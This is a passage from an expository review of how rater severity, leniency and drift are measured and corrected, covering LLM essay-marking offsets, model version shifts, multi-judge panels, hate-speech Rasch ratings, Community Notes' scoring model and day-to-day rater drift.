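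The low correlation also explains why matching the distribution of human marks did worse than subtracting an offset. Matching stretches the model's marks until they are as spread out as the human ones, which also stretches its mistakes. With a correlation of 0.515, the expected error is 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177 points. This calculation predicts almost the same error even with unlimited anchors, although Sunkavalli attributes the error to overfitting.

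Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, also finds that a straight-line correction improves little beyond 30 to 50 anchors. With 1,500 anchors, a small neural network that can fit curves had an average error of 0.320 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.359 for the straight line. With 100 anchors, the two were about equally accurate. However, Morandi simulated the judge, built a curved distortion into its scores and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges need a curved correction.

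Correcting the offset changed many pass/fail decisions. Nova Lite's marks were 148 points too low on average, and with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays, judged against the human marks. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 anchors reduced wrongful fails to 10 per cent but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 per cent. The model still misclassified 26 per cent of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions alone.

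A single offset may also be wrong for particular groups of students. On ENEM, the models' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker, because some essays reach the top fifth through a human marker's generosity, and a second marker would tend to give them lower marks.

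To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the models' marks with the other rater's. The models still compressed the scale in two of the four sets, but they did not in the third and stretched it in the fourth. Where models compress the scale, subtracting the same offset from every mark leaves weak writers' marks too high and strong writers' marks too low.

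### Why repeated marking doesn't make a score accurate

Models often give different marks when they read the same essay again, and averaging several marks reduces this variation. But averaging doesn't remove an offset, because the offset is the same in every mark. If a model marks 100 points too low, the average of a thousand marks will still be 100 points too low.

In the ENEM data, averaging a model's repeated marks for the same essay reduces the variance only a little. Differences in severity between models contributed 4,048 to the variance in marks, differences between models specific to particular essays and essay topics contributed 3,716, and variation between repeated marks contributed 1,877. Averaging k repeated marks divides only the last figure by k.

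| Marking procedure | Typical distance from the models' average view (points) |
|---|---|
| One mark | 98 |
| Average of three marks | 92 |
| Average of unlimited marks | 88 |
| One mark with the offset removed | 75 |

Removing the offset from a single mark therefore helps more than repeating the marking any number of times. The distances in the table leave out errors that the models share, so the distance from an essay's true quality would be larger.

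Much of the variation between repeated marks came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, one model gave the same marks every time, but no model's average severity moved by more than 9 points. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the best model would be as accurate as a second trained person, but this was true for only one of the four English sets.

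### Offsets that depend on the instructions

A model's offset can change with the wording of the marking instructions, so an analyst can't measure it once and use it everywhere. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the models' order of severity stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English instructions gave a rank correlation of only 0.56. With 11 models, that means about 12 of the 55 pairs changed order, compared with 3 in Portuguese.

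Asking for one overall ENEM mark instead of five separate ones also changed the models' severity, by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. The anchor essays should therefore come from the examination being marked, and the model should mark them with exactly the same instructions as the other essays.

Correcting severity did not clearly change which models agreed best with people. Sunkavalli compared the models' rankings before and after correction, using a measure of agreement that, unlike a correlation, is partly sensitive to offsets. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that could arise by chance. The test could not have detected smaller real effects. The result is therefore evidence that severity matters more for pass marks than for choosing a model, but it does not rule out an effect on that choice.

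### New versions of the same model

Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version can mark more harshly or leniently than the old one. All five changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change | Shift in average ENEM mark (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
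| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. In simulations, estimating a separate offset for each version from 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, though a single correction was typically off by 6.6 points. All the models ran on one company's servers, so a change in how that company ran them could account for part of a shift in scores.

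Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay the same and that such shifts would therefore go unnoticed. But a school can't work out from a change in agreement how many points to add or subtract.

A more direct check is to have both versions mark the same 20 essays and compare their marks. This needs no new human marks, and the quality of the essays cancels out. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays, because the difference between two versions' marks varies from essay to essay. Even for the pair with the least variation, a standard deviation of 47 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points.

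Based on these results, a school can first fix the exact instructions and, if the provider allows it, the model's version. It then obtains human marks for 30 to 100 anchor essays, has the model mark the same essays, and uses the average difference to correct the model's other marks. It has the model re-mark the anchors on a schedule and recalculates the difference if the marks have shifted. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating such a check whenever the provider, version, numerical precision or output settings change. The school should also keep the old marks because an old version can become unavailable, as when Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

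Repeating an ordinary statistical test too often causes false alarms, because each check is another chance to mistake noise for a change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a test with a 5 per cent error rate, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75 per cent of series in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap between the model's marks and the human marks has changed. If it hasn't, the bettor's expected wealth doesn't grow, so a stake of 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks the results. The method detected a real version change in all 60 test runs.

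### When a new version changes more than the offset

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models mark research proposals. Only the change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly shifted the offset. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different assessment of each. Its average score also changed, but subtracting an offset can't restore the lost distinctions between proposals.

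Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. A steeper slope could produce this pattern, but a straight line fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the gaps between the two versions' scores. Zhang and Yang recommend scoring the proposals again in such cases instead of converting the old scores.

They propose checking about 50 anchors for each of these problems before relying on a new version. Their results also show that estimates from anchors can get the size of a shift wrong. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the other proposals. With a correction based on the anchors, disagreements about which proposals passed a threshold fell from 33 to 19 per cent.

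### What remains after severity is removed

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied what people and models still disagree about after their ratings are corrected for severity. They used 1,600 summaries of news articles that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues then fitted the many-facet Rasch model, described in the section on clinical examiners, separately to the people's ratings and the models' ratings.

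The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37, even though each fit had corrected for the severity of individual raters. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of raters. With only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each quality fell from the Rasch model's predictions. People and language models had large gaps in different places, with a correlation of 0.15. For consistency, 74.7 per cent of the language models' gaps were above their overall median, compared with 50.8 per cent of the people's. For coherence, the figures were 34.8 per cent for language models and 57.3 per cent for people. Language models may have more difficulty checking a summary's facts against the article, while people may have more varied standards for coherence.

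Cong and colleagues call these gaps "residual hardness", but a large gap doesn't always mean that the summary is hard to judge. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality score. If every rater gives a fluent but false summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, the ratings will be far from the predictions even though all the raters agree. The gaps were much more closely related to disagreement among people than among models, so some of the models' gaps may arise because the models depart from the predictions in the same way. The study covers one dataset, one set of instructions and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

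### Combining several model judges

Developers often average several models' scores or take a majority vote, hoping that the models' errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

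The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Weighting the models by accuracy made little difference.

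In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) look for shared errors by editing the answers. They prove that language-model judges' scores alone, like human raters', can't always reveal a shared bias. They therefore use a language model or a simple rule to change an answer's length or layout while trying to preserve its quality, and have the judges score both versions. If one judge's score rises by 10 points and another's by 2, the first judge is more sensitive to the irrelevant change. The method reduces the parts of the scores that respond to such edits and gives less weight to the judges that respond most.

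This method was more accurate than the other ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, its average error was 26.8 per cent lower than that of the best alternative, but the reduction was only 2 to 5 per cent on the other five datasets with numerical scores. The method can't find a bias that nobody thought to test, and if an edit changed an answer's real quality, the method would remove part of what the judges should measure.

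Other corrections also need human-labelled examples. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects scores separately for groups of answers, such as long ones or those written by a model from the judge's own family. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel can add information but uses more of the available labels.

Editing answers can't replace anchor essays, because a judge's offset cancels when the analyst compares its scores for the two versions.

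## Ratings that mix leniency with viewpoint

Essay markers usually follow a guide that defines each mark, so a marker whose marks are always low is probably misapplying it. People who rate social media comments for hate speech have less guidance. Some give low ratings because they habitually avoid the ends of any scale, and others because they believe many offensive remarks fall short of hate speech. A model with one offset per rater subtracts both the habit and the belief.

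### Severity in hate-speech ratings

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) tried to place comments on a continuous scale from support for a group, through neutral remarks and insults, to calls for genocide. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and paid 11,143 US crowd workers to rate them. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was respectful, dehumanised a group or called for violence. They then fitted the many-facet Rasch model used for clinical examiners, replacing the candidate's ability with the comment's hatefulness and the station with the question.

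Severity lowers scores in this model too, which makes the word confusing. A severe rater needs a lot of evidence before calling a comment hateful, so most people would call that rater tolerant of offensive speech. Kennedy and colleagues also call severity the rater's "perspective".

Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a small reference set. The ordinary comments came in groups of four, and each group went into four batches, so shared comments linked all the workers. The estimated severities had a reliability of 94 per cent, meaning that sampling error accounts for only 6 per cent of their variance, so the workers differed in severity by much more than chance would explain. The reliability figure may be too high, because a worker who misreads a comment will probably misjudge it on several of the ten questions, while the model treats those answers as separate evidence.

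Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) cleaned the data for *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* by removing workers who answered too randomly or too quickly, as well as workers with extreme severities. These and other checks left 8,472 workers, about three-quarters of the original number. Some of the workers removed for extreme severity may have been careless, and others may have sincerely held unusual views.

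Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared language models with people on the same comments and questions. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severities of nine language models. These ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3. All nine were below the median for people, meaning that the models found hatefulness more readily than the typical human rater did. Llama 3.3's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's (exp(1.09) = 2.97). Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severities (a correlation of 0.52).

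### What invariance means

Rasch models require *invariance*, meaning that a comparison between two comments must give the same result whichever raters and questions are used. A rater's severity cancels when the rater answers the same question about both comments, as it does in pairwise choices, so every rater should find the same gap on the log-odds scale. Suppose a comment about Muslims has a hatefulness of 1.0 and one about gay people has 0.5. If a rater's severity is 0.8 logits higher for comments about Muslims, the gap changes from 0.5 to −0.3 and the order reverses, so a single severity value can't describe that rater.

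Invariance allows raters to disagree. Kennedy and colleagues expect raters with different severities to answer differently, and ask only that each rater apply one standard consistently. If the ratings don't fit the model, a Rasch researcher treats this as evidence of a problem with a question, a rater or the definition of hate speech, rather than making the model more flexible until it fits.

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each language model's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted. At a lenient 10 per cent significance threshold, 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group showed a change, when chance would produce about 13. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

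### Severity and the rater's identity

Raters' severities also depend on the target, in a way related to the raters' own identities. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied 4,276 Black and white workers who had rated comments about both Black and white people. They estimated each worker's severity separately for comments about each group, then subtracted the severity for Black targets from the severity for white targets. A positive difference means the worker finds hatefulness more readily when the target is Black.

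The median difference was 0.35 logits for Black workers and −0.03 for white workers, which Sachdeva and colleagues convert into odds ratios of 1.42 and 0.97. The gap of 0.38 logits between the two groups is more trustworthy than either median alone. The two severity scales differ by an unknown constant, as they do for unlinked groups of items, but subtracting one median from the other cancels it.

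The difference was also related to politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not to income or education. For example, liberals were relatively more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern workers were significantly more likely to find hatefulness in comments about their own group. These results are averages, and many individual workers showed no such pattern. They also concern differences between targets, so they don't show that any group of workers is more severe overall.

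### How hateful, and to how many people

Removing severity from the ratings leaves a measure of how hateful a comment is relative to others, but discards information about how many people find it hateful. The table shows why, for one yes/no question of average difficulty and two comments 2 logits apart.

| Raters' severities | Share who call the first comment hateful (hatefulness 1) | Share who call the second hateful (hatefulness −1) |
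|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 73% | 27% |
| All −1 | 88% | 50% |
| Half −2, half +2 | 61% | 39% |

The model estimates the same 2-logit gap in all three populations, but the second comment offends about a quarter of people in one and half in another. In the third, people are much more divided on both comments than one would expect from the scores.

An analyst who keeps the severities can recover these shares by predicting each rater's answer and averaging the predictions. Kennedy and colleagues' classifier allows something similar because it takes each rater's severity as an extra input, so it can predict how a tolerant or a sensitive person would answer. But the average describes the public only if the raters resemble the public, and crowd workers may not, especially after those with extreme severities are removed.

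### The Community Notes model

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, separates leniency from viewpoint explicitly. Users write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). By October 2024, they had written more than 1.28 million notes and given 78.8 million ratings, or about 62 per note. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, sets out the model that decides which notes to display:

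predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept i_u is the rater's leniency, an offset like an examiner's. The rater factor f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint, and it alone determines the note's score. The model estimates all these values from the ratings.

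Suppose raters on one side have a factor of +1 and raters on the other have −1, the overall mean is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient. Note A is very popular with one side only. Note B gets a mix of "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings from both sides.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the first side | eight ratings of 1 | five, averaging 0.7 |
| Ratings from the second side | two ratings of 0 | five, averaging 0.7 |
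| Raw average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5. Note A has the higher raw average but the lower intercept. In 2022, X rated a note as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower, and left notes in between waiting for more ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same 0.4 display threshold, so readers would see note B but not note A. Leniency has a separate effect, because if note B's raters each had an intercept of 0.15, the note's intercept would fall to 0.35 and readers would not see it.

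The actual calculation also shrinks the intercepts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) shows that a note's intercept is found by subtracting the other terms from its ratings, summing what remains, and dividing by n + λ, where n is the number of ratings and λ is a penalty. If λ were 2, note B's ten ratings would give it 5/12 = 0.42, just enough for display, but four equally good ratings would give it only 2/6 = 0.33. *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the algorithm, adds that the penalties lead the model to explain disagreement by viewpoint before it attributes general helpfulness to a note.

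### Where the neutral point lies

A note's intercept is the rating the model predicts from a rater of average leniency with a factor of zero, minus the overall mean. The ratings don't determine where zero lies relative to the two camps of raters, because adding a constant c to every rater's factor and subtracting c times the note's factor, f_n, from every note's intercept leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) nevertheless describes zero as the neutral midpoint between the camps.

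This can change which notes readers see. If a penalty on large rater factors acted alone, it would put zero at the average rater. If 70 per cent of the raters belonged to the first side, the two sides would then have factors of +0.6 and −1.4 instead of +1 and −1. Note A's intercept would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, high enough for the note to be displayed, even though no ratings had changed. Note B's intercept would stay the same because its factor is zero. The model's other penalties also affect the midpoint, so this calculation shows a possible weakness but doesn't estimate the size of any actual error.

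The scale of viewpoints also has only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses just one to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. If raters split over a subject along lines unrelated to the main division, one dimension can't represent the split, and the larger camp on that subject may push a note's intercept up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses 200 dimensions, but for a different purpose, to measure how similar raters are.

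### Evidence on how well Community Notes works

*Birdwatch* reports that notes chosen by this approach can inform readers and reduce the spread of misleading posts. Outside researchers have estimated that posts lose views after a note appears. These results cover only the notes that X displays, so they don't show whether the model wrongly withholds accurate notes, as it might when one side rejects a correction for political reasons.

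Ratings can also come from organized campaigns rather than from raters' habits or sincere opinions. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that earned a "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost the status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but the Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another. If the people who respond to such an appeal share a viewpoint, the model can attribute some of their ratings to that viewpoint. If they don't, their ratings lower the note's intercept like any others.

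X also gives contributors a reason to rate strategically. New contributors must earn points before they can write notes, and they earn them when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Someone who wants to write notes may therefore predict the note's status instead of giving their own opinion, which would make agreement across the two sides weaker evidence of helpfulness.

### Error or preference

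One position is that stable differences between raters distort the measurement of a common quantity, so analysts should remove them. The third population in the earlier table illustrates the case for doing this with hate speech. Four tolerant raters, each with a severity of 2, would flag the first comment 27 per cent of the time, and four sensitive raters, each with a severity of −2, would flag it 95 per cent of the time. The comment's treatment shouldn't depend on which four people saw it. Kennedy and colleagues' scale also has a definite meaning, since a call for genocide is more hateful than an insult wherever a rater sets the threshold for hate speech.

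But the researchers decided what that scale measures, wrote the questions and chose the reference comments. The scale's zero point is also a convention, so the scores can't determine how hateful a comment must be before a website should remove it.

The opposing position is that these differences are preferences, which developers should combine by a rule they have chosen openly. *Social choice theory* is the study of such rules, including voting systems. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it to decide whose feedback to collect, what form the feedback should take and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes how researchers define properties that a fair rule should have and prove that some existing training methods violate them.

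The choice of rule can matter more than correcting offsets. Suppose a website asks people to give a score from 0 to 10 to each of three ways of handling a borderline comment.

| Share of people | Leave it up | Add a warning | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 15% | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The website leaves the comment up if it counts first choices, but adds a warning if it picks the option with the highest average score (6.45). The warning also beats each alternative in a head-to-head majority vote, and it is the only option that everyone scores at 6 or more.

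Now suppose the first two groups score every option 2 points lower. Their first choices and the majorities stay the same, and all the averages fall by 1.7 points, so the warning still has the highest average. But only 15 per cent of people now give the warning 6 or more, while 45 per cent give that score to leaving the comment up. A website that counts scores of 6 or more would change its decision. As long as everyone scores every option, removing the 2 points affects the decision only under this rule. Removing them restores the intended result if they are a scoring habit, but hides an objection if they mean that most people find a warning unacceptable.

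If offsets are treated as preferences, a careless rater's mistakes count as votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* also raises the concern that inconsistent feedback from different people could make a system's behaviour inconsistent. If only four people rate a comment, their votes may represent the population badly, so an analyst who wants the population's verdict still needs severity estimates to predict how everyone else would have voted. For the first comment in the hate-speech example, the prediction is 61 per cent, whichever four people rated it.

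Community Notes draws on both positions. It removes leniency as an error and treats viewpoint as a real difference between people, but gives a note no credit for pleasing one side. That is a choice about how to settle disagreements, and the ratings alone don't determine it. In the worked example, two raters can keep hidden a note that eight others find helpful, while a simple majority vote would display it.

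Sachdeva and colleagues take a third view in their study of identity. They avoid the word "bias" because hate speech has no agreed correct label, but they still value the greater sensitivity of the people it targets and suggest interventions to help white raters reach it. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, similarly argue that raters who identify with the subject of a comment provide more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen ones. An analyst who accepts these arguments would give some raters' judgments more weight instead of subtracting their offsets or counting everyone equally.

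### Evidence that could separate the two

Anchor items with agreed answers can reveal some errors. If a rater says that an explicit call to kill a group contains no violence, inattention is a more likely explanation than a difference of values. But passing such a test doesn't show that the rater's other ratings reflect their values, because a tolerant rater and a sensitive one would both recognise an extreme case, whether they differ on milder ones out of habit or conviction.

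Anchors near the line would be more informative, but it is harder to agree on their answers. One of the reference comments told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. Sachdeva and Boudol report that 65.2 per cent of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine language models (22.2 per cent). They suspect that the models read this question more literally. A developer could test for this by giving raters a precise definition with examples. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the wording of the question. If raters understand the definition but say they disagree with it, the difference is one of opinion.

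A general scoring habit should affect every topic in the same way, so differences that vary by topic are evidence against one. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from two online studies, according to its abstract on the website Paper Digest. Conservative raters and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic, but more likely to call African American English toxic. A single offset cannot describe these raters, because they are lenient about one kind of post and strict about the other. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) offers a way to look for such patterns without assuming that any label is correct. It fits a separate Rasch model to posts about each of eight social groups, which gives every participant eight scores to compare.

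A rater's difference from others can vary by topic because of prejudice, knowledge that other raters lack, or a considered view about which groups need protection, so the variation alone doesn't show that the difference should be kept. A constant offset may also reflect a viewpoint rather than a habit, since someone who believes in very free speech may apply that belief to every topic.

Raters' stated reasons can help show whether their scores differ because of leniency or viewpoint. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports interviews with seven people who had experienced or studied online hate speech, and sorts their criteria into eight groups, including the speaker's intentions, the target's characteristics, the context and the effect of the words. If one rater gives a low score because the speaker was joking and another gives a high score because the joke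 would frighten its target, they disagree about what matters. A rater who says they never choose the top answer is describing a habit in how they use the scale. But people can invent reasons after rating, so their explanations are more convincing if they predict how the same people rate new comments.

An analyst can also test whether a difference reflects viewpoint by changing something that shouldn't affect a sincere judgment. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, severity rose significantly for four of the nine language models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Asking the questions one at a time lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. Differences that depend this much on the format of the questions probably don't reflect a viewpoint. The same test would work on people if half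 of the raters answered the questions in reverse order.

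## Raters whose standards move

A correction estimated last month helps today only if the rater's offset has changed little since. PACES examiners' severities were fairly stable over several sittings, and PRISM participants' scoring habits lasted through a task of about 70 minutes. But people tire, revise their standards as they see more work, and react to how others use their scores. A change over time in a rater's offset or slope is called *drift*.

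### Drift during an examination

When scores fall over the course of a day, it can be unclear whether examiners are becoming stricter or the later students are weaker. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, describe three earlier studies with this problem. In one, scores rose by 0.88 per cent per station, or 8.8 per cent over a ten-station examination. In another, they fell by 3.27 per cent between the first and last groups of students. The third found no general trend, although students examined late failed more often at one of its 12 stations.

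Yeates and colleagues held the performance constant by using the films from their 2021 study of a 12-station examination. Half of the examiners had watched the films on tablets between live students. Some saw a given film among their first eight performances, and others saw the same film later.

The 38 participating examiners gave the films 157 scores, which averaged 19.9 points early in the sequence and 18.6 late in it. This 1.3-point drop is 6.2 per cent of the scale and about a third of the scores' standard deviation (d = 0.35). Across the whole examination, 23.7 per cent of performances were close enough to the pass mark for a shift of this size to change the result at that station.

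The evidence was weaker when Yeates and colleagues analysed every score from the examination, including those of live students. The downward trend was not significant (p = 0.09). Its slope was −0.06 points per performance, or about half a point over eight performances, which differed in size from the slope in the first analysis. The examiners also knew which performances were films. Yeates and colleagues describe the finding as somewhat tentative.

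An examiner's standard may also depend on the previous performance. In earlier experiments, examiners gave lower scores after a good performance and higher scores after a poor one, a moderate effect (d = 0.6). The film study found no such contrast effect. Films averaged 19.5 points after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones, a small difference in the opposite direction that chance could easily explain.

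*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) models this effect by giving each rater a coefficient that links their severity to the ability of the candidate they scored immediately before. A positive coefficient means the rater becomes stricter after a strong candidate. A single offset cannot represent such a rater, because their severity changes from one candidate to the next.

### A severity that changes from day to day

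Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for each day. The severities follow a *Markov process*, in which today's value depends on the past only through yesterday's:

severity today = severity yesterday + random change

The random change averages zero. Its standard deviation, σ, differs between raters and is small for a steady one.

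Suppose a rater's severity was 0.5 yesterday, and today's marks alone suggest 1.1, with a standard error of 0.4. If yesterday's value is certain and σ is 0.2, the best estimate for today is

0.5 + (1.1 − 0.5) × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.62

With a σ of 0.6, it would be 0.92. This is the shrinkage formula from the first section, but it pulls the estimate towards the rater's own previous severity instead of the group average.

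Uto asked ten raters to mark essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-point scale. Each rater marked a quarter of the essays on each of four days, in a different random order. Uto told five more raters to mark in unusual ways, such as becoming stricter every day.

Most of the ten ordinary raters changed little in severity. The least steady went from −0.58 on the first day to −0.94 on the second and −0.36 on the fourth, on a scale where students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. The model also detected the drift of the rater told to become stricter, whose severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

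Uto compared this model with one that estimates each day's severity independently. For the ordinary raters, the Markov model scored 3,133.9 and the independent model scored 3,152.3 on a measure of how well a model should predict new marks, where lower is better. This is evidence that a rater's severities on neighbouring days are related. It doesn't show that allowing for drift is better than ignoring it, because the comparison doesn't include a model with one fixed severity per rater.

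Better estimates of severity also improved the estimates of students' abilities only slightly. In simulations with two raters per essay, the Markov model reduced the typical error in the daily severities from 0.401 to 0.277, but the error in students' abilities only fell from 0.569 to 0.552. The model would probably do less well with real raters, because the simulated severities followed the process that the model assumes.

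In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied ratings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch between March and August 2026. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, so the two can be compared within nine batches. B was always stricter, by between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.015), but a constant correction would still have worked fairly well. Correcting B's scores by 0.66, the gap in their first shared batch, would have left an error of at most 0.24 standard deviations in the other eight.

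Ignoring the gap would have been much worse. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations per month, because the stricter reviewer took over half of the scoring while the agent was improving. Scores adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.102 per month.

### When an old correction still helps

Suppose that raters' offsets average zero and have the same variance T in two periods, and that the correlation between a rater's old and new offsets is r. If the analyst makes no correction, the variance due to offsets is T. If the analyst knows the old offsets exactly and subtracts them from the new scores, the remaining variance is

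T + T − 2rT = 2T(1 − r)

This is less than T only if the correlation r is greater than 1/2. When r is lower, the correction mostly removes offsets that the raters no longer have, which adds new errors.

Subtracting a fraction w of the old offset leaves T(1 − 2wr + w²). This is smallest when w = r, where it equals T(1 − r²). Because that is never more than T, a partial correction of the right size can't do harm on average, however much the raters have drifted.

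In practice, the old offset is an estimate with a sampling variance of V. Subtracting it in full now leaves 2T(1 − r) + V, so r has to exceed 1/2 + V/(2T). The best fraction becomes

w = rT / (T + V)

and leaves T(1 − r²T/(T + V)). The table gives the remaining variance for T = 1 and V = 0.25, the values for a rater with sixteen comparisons in the first section. Making no correction leaves a variance of 1.

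| Correlation between old and new offsets | Known offset, subtracted in full | Known offset, best fraction | Estimated offset, subtracted in full | Estimated offset, best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.65 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

If a rater's old and current offsets have a correlation of 0.6, correcting for the full old offset helps when that offset is known exactly but does slight harm when it is estimated.

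An analyst can find the best fraction of an old estimate to subtract without separating drift from sampling error. If the sampling errors in two rounds of estimates are independent and have the same variance, the best fraction equals the observed correlation between the rounds, rT/(T + V). Subtracting the whole estimate is better than subtracting nothing only if this correlation is above 1/2. For PACES examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the correlation between earlier and later estimates was 0.60. Subtracting 60 per cent of an old estimate would then reduce the expected squared error 1.8 times as much as subtracting all of it.

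A badly chosen fraction can still do harm. If the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.9 when it is really 0.3, the fraction is 0.72 and the remaining variance is 1.22.

Among Uto's ten ordinary raters, the estimated severities for the first and fourth days have a correlation of about 0.91. The true correlation is probably lower, since the model pulls the estimates for neighbouring days together, but a three-day-old correction would probably help with most of these raters. It would fail for the rater who deliberately became stricter, moving from 0.90 below the ordinary raters' average to 0.63 above it. Subtracting the first day's offset on the fourth day would increase that rater's error from 0.63 to 1.53.

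### Shifts that many raters share

The calculation above assumes that offsets average zero in both periods. If all the raters become stricter together, the change is a shared bias, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

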